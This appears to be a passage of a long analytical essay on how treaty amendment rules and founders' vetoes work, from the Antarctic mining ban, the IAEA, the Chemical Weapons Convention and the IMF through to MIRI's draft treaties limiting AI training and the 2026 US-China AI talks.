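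The last step is the American exit, which lets any party give notice that it is leaving the Protocol if an amendment has not entered into force three years after its adoption. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the notice. Suppose a conference adopted a mining regime in March 2050 and Chile refused to ratify it. Any party could give notice from March 2053 and be free of the mining ban as early as March 2055, though it would still belong to the 1959 treaty.

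A state that wants to mine cannot withdraw this way on its own, because the conference must first adopt an amendment. Adoption requires the support of at least 20 of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, so any seven of them could block both the amendment and any withdrawals. Any one of the 26 could stop an adopted amendment from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, but could not stop other states from then withdrawing. After 2048, a government that refuses to ratify a widely supported mining regime will therefore risk mining by states that have left the Protocol, without the controls in that regime.

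The mining ban has no end date, although many people believe that it expires in 2048 (the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*; *The Antarctic Treaty* from ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups). A review will take place only if a consultative party asks for one. In 2016 the 29 consultative parties unanimously promised to keep the ban as a matter of the highest priority, in a resolution that the United States had initiated (Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctica* (2016)). Such a promise is easy to make while no review is possible. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) notes that Russia claims credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's oil and gas, which it puts at a potential 70 billion tons.

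Great powers usually seek a founders' veto to protect an activity they want to continue. In the Madrid Protocol of 1991, 26 states used one to make it harder to permit mining in Antarctica, which none of them had begun. Britain and the United States therefore gave up little by agreeing to it. A similar clause would have been much harder to obtain if drilling had already started.

### The price of unanimity

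The Protocol could not enter into force until all 26 consultative parties of 1991 had ratified it. The delegations had spent two years changing the text to suit every government, and all 26 ratified within little more than six years. If each party had had an independent 80 per cent chance of ratifying, all 26 would have done so only about once in 330 attempts. Japan deposited its instrument on 15 December 1997 and the Protocol took effect thirty days later, so Japan was apparently the last to ratify.

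The drafters also kept the Protocol separate from Article XII. The Protocol supplements the 1959 treaty and expressly does not amend it, so a party can stay out of the Protocol without losing its membership in the treaty. By the Secretariat's list, 13 of the 29 parties without a vote have joined the Protocol, so the mining ban binds 42 states. The other 16 have a strong reason to join, because since 1998 the consultative parties have not been allowed to consider an application for consultative status from a state outside the Protocol. Every new veto holder must therefore accept the mining ban first.

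Unanimity has worked less well for the rules on accidents. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex to the Protocol that settles who pays for cleaning up an environmental emergency such as an oil spill. It needs the approval of every state that was a consultative party at the time, so any of them can block it without voting against it. Twenty years later Daily Maverick listed nine that had not approved it: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In April 2026 the Japanese foreign ministry still described the annex as not in force.

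The Protocol treats silence as consent to smaller changes. An amendment to the annex on environmental impact assessment, for example, takes effect a year after the meeting that adopts it unless a consultative party objects or asks for more time. Each consultative party can still block the change, but only by objecting.

Outsiders may not find out who objected, because the meetings are closed and the official reports often attribute a position only to "some parties". In June 2026 the parties published their latest minutes unusually early, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for more openness (Walters 2026, *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*). Closed meetings make a veto easier to use, since a government risks little political damage from an objection that its public never hears about.

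### Who can afford the research test

The research test can be criticized for limiting votes to governments that can afford polar expeditions. Critics of the treaty made a broader version of this complaint at the United Nations. Beck, a historian of the dispute, records that in 1991 the General Assembly discussed Antarctica for the ninth year running and passed two more critical resolutions. He also records that the mining ban did not satisfy the critics. They also objected to the participation of South Africa, then still under white minority rule. South Africa remains the only African country among the treaty's 58 parties.

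The consultative parties make the problem worse by the way they apply the test. Nearly every successful applicant since Poland has built a station, although the treaty also accepts an expedition. The 2016 study compared the number of beds at each country's stations with its published Antarctic research from 2011 to 2015 and found that beds were a poor guide to research output, which ranged from 0.29 papers per bed to more than 41. Argentina, Chile and Russia, which each run many stations, published much less per bed than other large programmes. Stations also damage the scarce ice-free ground that penguins and seals use. A test based on publications would be cheaper to pass and less harmful to wildlife, but it would also favour countries with well-funded universities.

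The treaty's defenders can reply that the deciding group has more than doubled since 1959 and now includes Brazil, China, Ecuador, India, Peru and Uruguay. The Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty* calculates that the consultative parties have 55 per cent of the world's population. China and India account for much of that. The mean population of a consultative party is about 148 million, but the median is 44 million.

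This growth is a fair reply to the charge that the founders kept the veto for themselves, and neither the UN Charter nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty has gained as many new veto holders. But most of it came between 1977 and 1990, when fourteen states earned a vote while the parties were negotiating over minerals and facing criticism at the UN. Only three states have earned one since.

Several rich countries also have no vote, so money does not explain all of the slowdown. The 2016 study concluded that Canada, Denmark and Switzerland might reasonably claim as much research activity as existing consultative parties, even without their own stations. *La Conférence internationale sur l'Antarctique s'achève sur de nombreux désaccords* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the consultative parties failed to agree on admitting Canada, Belarus and Türkiye at their May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima. Canada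 has belonged to the treaty since 1988. At the same meeting, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, which nearly all the other consultative parties supported.

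## Treaties without a named founders' veto: outer space, the IAEA, chemical weapons and the IMF

States have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have amended the UN Charter only three times. The founders' vetoes may explain this, but treaties also stay the same for other reasons. Comparing these two treaties with agreements that name no founder as a veto holder is one way to find out how much the veto matters.

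| Agreement and year it took effect | What an amendment needs | Whom it binds | Amendments in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Acceptance by a majority of the parties | Parties that accept it | None |
| IAEA Statute, 1957 | A two-thirds vote, then acceptance by two thirds of the members | All members | Three |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Votes from a majority of the parties and none against, then ratification by every state that voted for it | All parties | None, apart from technical changes to annexes |
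| Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), 1945 | Acceptance by three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes | All members | Seven |

### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and bars states from claiming territory on the Moon or elsewhere in space. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft in June 1966 and settled most of the text between them. Both had insisted on a veto over amendments to the test ban treaty three years earlier, but Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty gives them none. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, and it binds only those that accept. The treaty has just under 120 parties, so about 60 acceptances are enough.

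The drafters did control the treaty's entry into force, which required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, along with two other states.

The Outer Space Treaty has no veto holders, yet nobody has amended it in almost sixty years. This casts doubt on the theory that vetoes have kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty unchanged, because the two treaties are similar in other ways. They opened for signature seventeen months apart, had the same main drafters, and apply an amendment only to the parties that accept it.

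Part of the reason is that a majority cannot achieve much under Article XV. Suppose 70 states accepted a ban on all weapons in orbit, including conventional ones, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Those three could still put conventional weapons in orbit, while most of the 70 have none to put there. China and Russia presumably saw this in 2008, when they took their proposed ban on weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament. The United States could block the proposal there, but an amendment that it could ignore would have been of no use to them.

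Some proposals also lack support. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international system to manage their extraction. It took effect in 1984 because, as a separate treaty, it needed only five ratifications. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China have stayed out. An amendment adding the same rule to the Outer Space Treaty would have fallen about forty acceptances short.

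The United States has moved in the opposite direction without amending any treaty. A 2015 law lets American companies own the resources they extract in space. Since 2020, more than fifty states have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led political declaration under which such extraction is not inherently a territorial claim.

A treaty can therefore stay unchanged for decades without a veto. A veto can still matter, though. Without one, the test ban's amendment clause could have imposed a new duty on a great power that refused it, which Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty cannot do. That difference may be why the two superpowers did without a veto in the Outer Space Treaty.

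### The IAEA's long wait for a larger Board

The IAEA Statute is a better test, because its amendments bind all members once two thirds of them have accepted the change. Article XVIII, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, first requires approval by two thirds of the states voting at the General Conference, where all members sit. A member that rejects an amendment can leave the Agency. As with the Outer Space Treaty, the leading powers had a special role only at the start, when the Statute needed 18 ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

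The members have amended the Statute three times, and the IAEA notes that all three changes concerned Article VI, on the composition of the Board of Governors. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces how the Board grew from 23 seats to 35. The Conference adopted the first enlargement in 1961, after complaints that the elections had left Africa and the Middle East without seats they had expected. The enlargement took effect in February 1963. A larger expansion followed in 1973. An amendment adopted in 1984 made room for China, and took effect in 1989 according to the IAEA, or in 1990 according to Mayhew.

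Members of the IAEA's Board of Governors can veto amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Board's enlargements since 1968 have raised the possible number of veto holders from 25 to 35 without changing the treaty's text.

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved a further enlargement of the Board, to 43 seats. The outgoing Board now chooses 13 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the Conference elects 22. The amendment would raise those numbers to 18 and 25, adding up to eight veto holders under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a change to that treaty, all 43 would accept it about once in 15,000 attempts, a sixth as often as the present 35.

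Twenty-seven years later the enlargement is still not in force. Acceptances came fairly quickly at first, and the IAEA had counted 21 by July 2001. They have since slowed considerably, while new members keep joining the Agency and raising the number of acceptances needed to reach two thirds.

| Date | Acceptances | Number needed | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| July 2019 | 62 | 114 | 52 |
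| July 2021 | 62 | 116 | 54 |
| July 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
| April 2026 | 70 | 121 | 51 |

The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) gives the 2025 figures, and the agency's earlier reports give those for 2019 and 2021. The 2007 count is based on the dates on which governments accepted. For 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger and Senegal to the IAEA's list. The last threshold is two thirds of the 181 members that CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* reported in December 2025. Since August 2007, 23 more states have accepted and the threshold has risen by 25, so the amendment is now two acceptances further from taking effect.

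Great-power opposition doesn't explain this. France and the United Kingdom accepted the amendment in 2001. The United States, Russia and China have not, but it would still be 48 acceptances short if all three did. American acceptance might persuade some other governments to act, though British and French acceptance had no obvious effect of that kind.

According to Mayhew, developing countries pressed for a larger Board, while developed countries resisted or slowed it. In the 1980s, the United States circulated a paper warning that a Board of 44 would find consensus harder, cost more and be difficult to schedule. This divide is much clearer in the negotiations than in the acceptances. Forty of the 70 states that have accepted the amendment are European and only ten are African, although the African Group put forward its own enlargement proposal in 1997.

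Inertia probably explains much of the delay. A state that accepts the amendment gets no extra seat until dozens of others have accepted it too, and few legislatures are likely to treat the allocation of IAEA seats as urgent. A change from annual to two-year budgets, which the Conference approved on the same day in 1999, has not entered into force either, even though it takes no state's seat and requires no agreement about regions.

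Even if two thirds of the members accept the enlargement, it cannot take effect under the 1999 text until every member has been assigned to one of the eight geographical areas within which members compete for seats. The Board must adopt a list of these assignments and the General Conference must confirm it, in each case by 90 per cent of those voting. Some states belong to no area because no group has let them in.

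The dispute over this list is mainly about Israel. In July 1998 Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, said they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before there was peace in the region. Slovenia's compromise of June 1999 raised the majority required for the list from two thirds to 90 per cent. It also required any later change to the list to have consensus within each area affected.

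On a full Board of 35, four votes against can stop the list and so keep the amendment from taking effect. Members approved the amendment under the Statute's amendment clause, which gives nobody a veto. In the General Conference, 101 states voted for or against a 2023 resolution on members without an area, and eleven opponents could have blocked a list in a vote of that size.

Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some said that even having one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several. After three decades of trying to join a group, Kazakhstan announced in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat. The Far East group then admitted Kazakhstan under an informal deal. Twelve members still have no area, and most of them have not accepted the amendment that would give them one.

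The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoided this problem. An annex to the treaty already assigns states to regions, with Israel in the Middle East and South Asia (University of Oslo, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). Once the treaty is in force, two thirds of the parties voting can add a state to the annex, but any other change to it requires consensus.

The Security Council's enlargement took only about 20 months, although five states could have vetoed it. The enlargement of the IAEA's Board does not require any particular state's approval, but its supporters set no deadline and, unlike the African and Asian states at the UN, had no way to make the existing arrangement worse for those who delayed. The IAEA's record suggests that a high threshold can block change as effectively as a veto.

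### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its 193 parties to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Under Article XV, a third of the parties can require a conference on a proposed amendment. At least 97 parties must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against. If it passes, it binds every party 30 days after all the states that voted for it have ratified it.

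Every party can therefore veto an amendment by voting against it at the conference, and any state that votes in favour can still block it by not ratifying it. A party that abstains has no veto. If 110 parties vote for an amendment and the other 83 abstain or stay away, the amendment will bind those 83 once the 110 have ratified it, even if the 83 never do. A government that likes an amendment but doubts that its own legislature would ratify it might therefore help it more by abstaining, as long as enough others vote in favour.

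This equal veto avoids the complaint that Dahomey made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it protects small states as much as large ones. It also makes amendment very difficult. If each of the 193 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of voting no, the chance of no negative votes would be about one in seven. The parties have never amended the Convention by this route. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same no-negative-vote rule.

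The drafters could accept such a rigid rule because they added a procedure for making technical changes to most of the annexes. Chemists can always make new compounds, so the lists of chemicals that parties must declare and open to inspection would soon go out of date if every addition needed a full amendment.

A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Convention. The Director-General has 60 days to assess it, and the 41-state Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal. If the Council favours the change and no party objects in the following 90 days, the change passes. If a party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. A change normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the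 Director-General announces that it has been approved.

An objection therefore delays a technical change but can't block it. This is the main difference from the full procedure, in which a single vote against an amendment defeats it.

The parties used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the lists of controlled chemicals. Soviet scientists developed them during the Cold War. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but Novichoks were not on Schedule 1, the list with the strictest rules on production, declaration and inspection.

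| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of Novichoks |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia proposes a longer list of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint Western proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and a shortened version of Russia's, both by consensus |
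| 7 June 2020 | The additions take effect for all parties |

The Council acted exactly 90 days after the joint proposal, the last day allowed. Some party must then have objected, because the proposal would otherwise have passed in April without going to the Conference. The objector was most likely Russia, whose own proposal the Council had not recommended. Over the next few months, Russia dropped one of its five groups of chemicals and the other governments accepted the rest. The final additions included the carbamates, a family of nerve agents that was not in the Western proposal.

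Russia had a good reason to settle, because it knew it could lose a two-thirds vote. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference had voted 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to let the Organisation identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Under the full amendment procedure, Russia could have blocked the additions with its vote alone and would have had much less reason to drop part of its own list.

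The first change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals took just under 20 months from proposal to legal effect, about as long as the enlargement of the Security Council. It came into force without any legislature ratifying it, because the parties had agreed to the procedure when they joined. But the procedure covers only administrative and technical matters, and the Conference can decide by a two-thirds vote whether a disputed proposal qualifies. Such a majority might interpret "technical" too broadly, so governments that worry about this have an interest in keeping the permitted subjects narrow.

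### The IMF's unnamed veto holder

The IMF lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign debts or their import bills. Its amendment clause, Article XXVIII, names no state. An amendment needs acceptance by three fifths of the members (115 of 191) who together hold 85 per cent of the total votes. It then binds all members. A few changes, such as removing a member's right to withdraw, need every member's acceptance.

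Votes depend mostly on quotas, the sums that members pay in, which roughly reflect the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so the other members cannot reach 85 per cent without it. No other country has even half its share. Germany, France, Britain and Italy could block a proposal only if all four acted together.

The threshold was lower under the original Articles of 1944, which required 80 per cent of the votes for an amendment, so a state needed more than 20 per cent to block one. The United States then had roughly a third of the votes. Its share fell as other economies recovered and new members joined, and by the mid-1970s it was close to a fifth. The Second Amendment, which took effect in 1978, raised the threshold to 85 per cent. Had the threshold stayed at 80 per cent, the United States would have lost its veto soon afterwards and could not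 block an amendment alone today.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The change needed American acceptance, and it preserved a veto that the United States would otherwise have lost as its economic weight declined. The permanent members of the Security Council have never needed such a change, because the Charter names them. A state whose veto depends on a percentage of the votes may need the rules changed as its share falls, but it can insist on that change while it still has enough votes to block amendments.

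The American share of the votes is now only about one and a half percentage points above the 15 per cent needed for a veto. A redistribution of quotas could push it below that level, but such changes also require 85 per cent of the votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. The United States can therefore block changes that would end its veto, as the Security Council's permanent members can.

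Even so, the IMF's members have amended the Articles seven times, more often than UN members have amended the Charter. The amendments created a new reserve asset, ended the system of fixed exchange rates, and changed how members choose directors. A founder with a veto will accept many changes if they suit it or do it little harm, so the veto alone is a poor predictor of how often a treaty changes.

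### When a founder's legislature holds the veto

American law forbids the president to accept an IMF amendment without Congress's approval. The president's support is therefore not enough, as the reform of December 2010 showed.

On 15 December 2010 the IMF's governors, mostly finance ministers and central bankers, approved a package that the US administration had helped to negotiate. It would double the quotas and shift more than six percentage points of the total to countries whose quotas were too small for their economic weight, mainly emerging economies. China would become the third-largest member. An amendment would also let members elect all the Fund's executive directors, ending the right of the five largest members to appoint their own. The new quotas could not take effect until the amendment did, and the governors hoped to finish by October 2012.

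The United States gave up very little under the package. Its share of the votes would fall from about 16.7 to 16.5 per cent, and it would keep its veto. Most of the money for its larger quota would come from a credit line it had already promised to the Fund. Congress still took five years to approve the package.

The Obama administration did not press Congress hard until after the 2012 presidential election. In March 2014 Senate Democrats attached the reform to an aid bill for Ukraine, then removed it because House Republicans objected. Congress also left it out of a large spending bill at the end of that year. Opponents worried about the risk to American taxpayers and about the Fund's large loans to European governments such as Greece. By then more than 140 members had accepted the amendment, well over the required three fifths, but without the United States they could not reach 85 per cent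 of the votes.

Congress finally approved the reform in a spending bill that President Obama signed on 18 December 2015. In return, Congress asked for an end to the exemption that had let the Fund lend to Greece without judging the country's debt likely to be sustainable. The Fund's board abolished the exemption in January 2016, and the amendment took effect on 26 January, more than five years after the governors had approved it.

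China and other emerging economies had by then founded two lenders, the New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Frustration with the delay probably strengthened the case for them, but both mainly finance infrastructure, and China had other reasons to want them. The banks gave their founders influence that did not depend on a vote in Washington, though they could not replace the Fund.

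An earlier amendment took even longer to come into force. The governors approved it in September 1997 to allow a special issue of the Fund's reserve asset, largely for countries that had joined too late to receive any. It took effect almost twelve years later, in August 2009, once Congress had authorised American acceptance. Few people outside the Fund noticed the delay, and no American official had to announce a veto.

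The legislature's role also affects agreements in which the United States has no veto. Under a provision reproduced by FindLaw and confirmed by an official note on GovInfo, the government loses its authority to take part in the IAEA if the Senate formally refuses to consent to an amendment of the Statute that the Agency has adopted. The provision's drafters evidently wanted the Senate to be able to take the country out of the Agency if other members imposed a change it would not accept. For a senator who dislikes the larger Board but wants to stay in the IAEA, the safest course is for the Senate never to vote on the amendment. That inaction alone cannot block the amendment, which is 51 acceptances short. In the IMF, the same inaction by Congress was enough to hold up all the other members.

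## Draft AI treaties: from consent of all parties to consent of the United States and China

States have never concluded a binding agreement that limits or supervises the development of the most capable AI systems, so amendment clauses for such treaties exist only in model texts written by researchers. Two of these texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's September 2025 draft requires every party to consent to an amendment, while its November 2025 draft requires only the consent of the United States and China.

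### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI, but so far the talks have been about sharing information, not about limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in the United States in September 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). At their Washington summit that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

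The two governments' accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept to "AI". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defines an incident, since the word could cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo pointed out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

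On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* a common scale for grading risks, and rules on which incidents to report and how fast, with consequences for failing to report. It also called for more countries to have a say, which neither government has yet arranged.

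Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. Without a text there is nothing to amend, and either president can drop the understanding or describe it differently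 without the other's consent.

The two governments set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue and prepared for it in their trade negotiations. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue also cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, mainly to deal with tariffs.

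A treaty looks unlikely any time soon. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

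### The September 2025 draft: a veto for every party

MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (computing operations), and an International Superintelligence Agency would supervise smaller runs down to 10^22 FLOP. MIRI presents the draft as an illustration and admits to being "not well-versed in international law", so it would be unfair to judge the text as if governments had negotiated it for years. But experienced negotiators could also run into the problem its amendment clause raises.

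Any party may propose an amendment by sending it to the agency's Director-General, who circulates it. At least a third of the parties must support considering it. Paragraph 4 of Article XIV, in *Treaty Revision Process*, then requires all parties to accept the amendment, "with no negative votes". Every party therefore has the same veto, whether it is the United States or Bolivia.

Under paragraph 5, a proposal that the agency's Executive Council recommends to the parties passes unless one of them rejects it within 90 days. Suppose every party except Bolivia accepts an amendment and Bolivia never replies. The amendment would wait indefinitely under paragraph 4 but pass after 90 days under paragraph 5. The Council decides by simple majority whether to recommend a proposal, so that majority can make a party's silence count as consent instead of blocking the amendment.

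The wording of paragraph 5 is very close to the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for technical changes, which may explain the confusion. In that convention, the 90-day rule applies only to annexes and similar matters, and full amendments follow a separate procedure. Paragraph 5 of MIRI's draft makes more sense as a faster route for full amendments, although the text should make this explicit. It could also be read as covering only technical changes, but it would then apply to little besides annexes, because the draft already has another procedure for technical changes that needs no approval from the parties.

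On either reading, a single party can still stop an amendment by objecting. In practice, the readings differ in how many governments have to act. In a treaty with 150 parties, for example, each government might independently have a 90 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, a 9 per cent chance of never dealing with it and a 1 per cent chance of rejecting it.

| Rule | What must happen | Chance that the amendment passes |
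|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 4 | All 150 accept | 0.9^150, or about 1 in 7 million |
| Paragraph 5 | None of the 150 rejects it | 0.99^150, or about 22% |

The figures are invented, but the 9 per cent for inaction is, if anything, too low. In the International Atomic Energy Agency, 111 of 181 members have not accepted the 1999 enlargement of the Board, and few of them have said publicly that they oppose it.

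Treating silence as consent has a drawback, however, because few legislatures could debate a treaty amendment and vote on it within 90 days. A government that needs its legislature's approval would have to either let the amendment bind the country without a vote or reject it as a precaution. The United States, where a treaty normally needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, might well reject every substantial amendment for this reason. A rule meant to stop inactive governments from blocking amendments could then lead governments to object to amendments they do not oppose.

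The draft also calls for a conference every three years to review how the treaty is working. Article XIV gives these conferences no power to make amendments, so parties cannot use them to bypass the veto.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence already gives every party an equal veto over amendments. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It isn't a treaty on frontier AI and sets no limits on training. Under Article 28, the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, which enters into force thirty days after every party has accepted it. Countries outside the Council, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, can join the convention but have no vote in the Committee. They can block an amendment by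 not accepting it, but they can't get one approved if the European governments oppose it.

### Thresholds that a majority can change

MIRI's September draft makes its numbers much easier to change than the rest of its text. Article III allows the Director-General to propose changes to definitions and inspection methods. If the Executive Council cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting can approve it. The Director-General can also change a training threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

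The Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by the Conference of the Parties. This matches the Security Council's composition, but no member has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all vote, six votes can change the global limit on AI training, the treaty's most important number. All six could come from elected members. The United States and China could each veto amendments to the treaty's articles, but each would have only one of the Council's 15 votes on the training limit.

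I doubt that the United States or China would sign this treaty. Each could veto a new sentence in the preamble, but six other states could close its largest training projects over its objection. The great powers that wrote the UN Charter, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept vetoes over the obligations that mattered most to them, and this treaty gives the two governments no such veto.

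The majorities are also the wrong way round, because the Council needs two thirds of its members, or ten votes, to authorise an exception for something like medical research or self-driving cars, but only six to eight votes to raise the threshold for everybody. The Director-General's control over proposals is a partial safeguard. The treaty also requires a full amendment for "fundamental revisions" of an article's purpose, which would surely include raising the threshold a thousandfold but might not include raising it tenfold. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of the parties settles disputes about whether a proposed change is technical, but MIRI's draft doesn't assign that decision to anyone.

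### The November 2025 draft: consensus between two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit of 10^24 FLOP but replaces the governing arrangements. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and an amendment takes effect when the Council reaches consensus. The other parties may recommend changes but have no vote.

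The United States and China can therefore each block any amendment, which makes this a founders' veto with named holders. If 118 other states joined and all wanted a stricter limit, China alone could refuse it, much as Britain could refuse a ban on underground tests in 1991. This veto goes well beyond the earlier examples because, if the United States and China agreed to relax the limit, the 118 could not stop them. In the test ban treaty, by contrast, the three founders need the votes of about half the other parties to amend it.

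| Treaty or draft | Consent needed to adopt an amendment | Consent needed for it to take effect | What the founders can change by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Majority of the parties, including all three founders | Ratification by the same kind of majority | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Majority of the parties, including all nuclear-weapon states and parties on the IAEA Board | Ratification by the same kind of majority | Nothing |
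| MIRI, September 2025 | All parties | Acceptance by all, or no rejection within 90 days of a Council recommendation | Nothing |
| MIRI, November 2025 | The United States and China | No further consent | Any part of the text |

The closest precedent is the Antarctic Treaty, which the consultative parties can amend without the votes of the others. But there are 29 consultative parties, they must also ratify the amendment, and other countries can qualify to join them. A party that refuses the amendment leaves the treaty but keeps its ships and laboratories.

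The Senate would presumably consent to the original agreement, but because amendments need no ratification, an American representative could then rewrite it with a Chinese counterpart without a Senate vote. In 1963 the founders' veto reassured the Senate because no amendment could bind the country without the senators' approval, whereas here the president alone holds the veto. The Senate could make its consent conditional on a vote before the president accepts any amendment, as Congress has done by law for the International Monetary Fund. The agreement would then be about as slow to change as the Fund's Articles, where American approval of one reform took five years.

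### The case for two deciders

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties must approve a change. Their argument holds up to a point, since two governments are much more likely to agree than 150 are.

However, the new rule is less flexible than MIRI's earlier procedure for thresholds. In the September draft, no single state can stop the Council from lowering the training limit, and the Director-General can lower it immediately. In the November draft, either the United States or China can block the change. The two-member Council is quicker only for changes to the articles themselves, which required everyone's consent in the September draft. It is less obvious that the articles need to be changed at short notice, since better algorithms may make a training limit outdated but probably not the rule on how a country leaves the agreement.

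The flexibility would also shrink as the Council grew. Scher and colleagues expect that it may admit other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". Under a consensus rule every new member gains a veto, so the two original members would have good reason to keep others out. Obvious candidates include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. But China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory and could veto its admission.

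The rule also protects the agreement against weakening, because neither government can loosen it alone. As rivals, the two might be expected to watch each other closely, but they are unlikely to form their wishes independently. They have the largest AI industries, and a breakthrough that made training more profitable would tempt both. If each had a 30 per cent chance of wanting a looser limit in a given decade, the chance that both would want one would be 9 per cent if their wishes were independent. It would be 30 per cent if they always wanted the same thing, in which case their rivalry would give no protection.

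In 1963, the American and Soviet delegations negotiating the test ban foresaw that they might later want to loosen it together, though they would still have had to persuade other parties. The United States and China might also want to loosen an AI treaty together. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, any non-nuclear state on the IAEA Board can block the nuclear powers from agreeing among themselves to loosen the rules. The November draft gives no third state that power, although a third state would often have the strongest interest in using it, because a country that has given up training large models gains nothing from a relaxation that only American and Chinese companies can exploit.

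The commentary to the draft describes revision as requiring substantial support from the parties, but the clause requires the support of two. The description would fit the September draft and may be left over from it.

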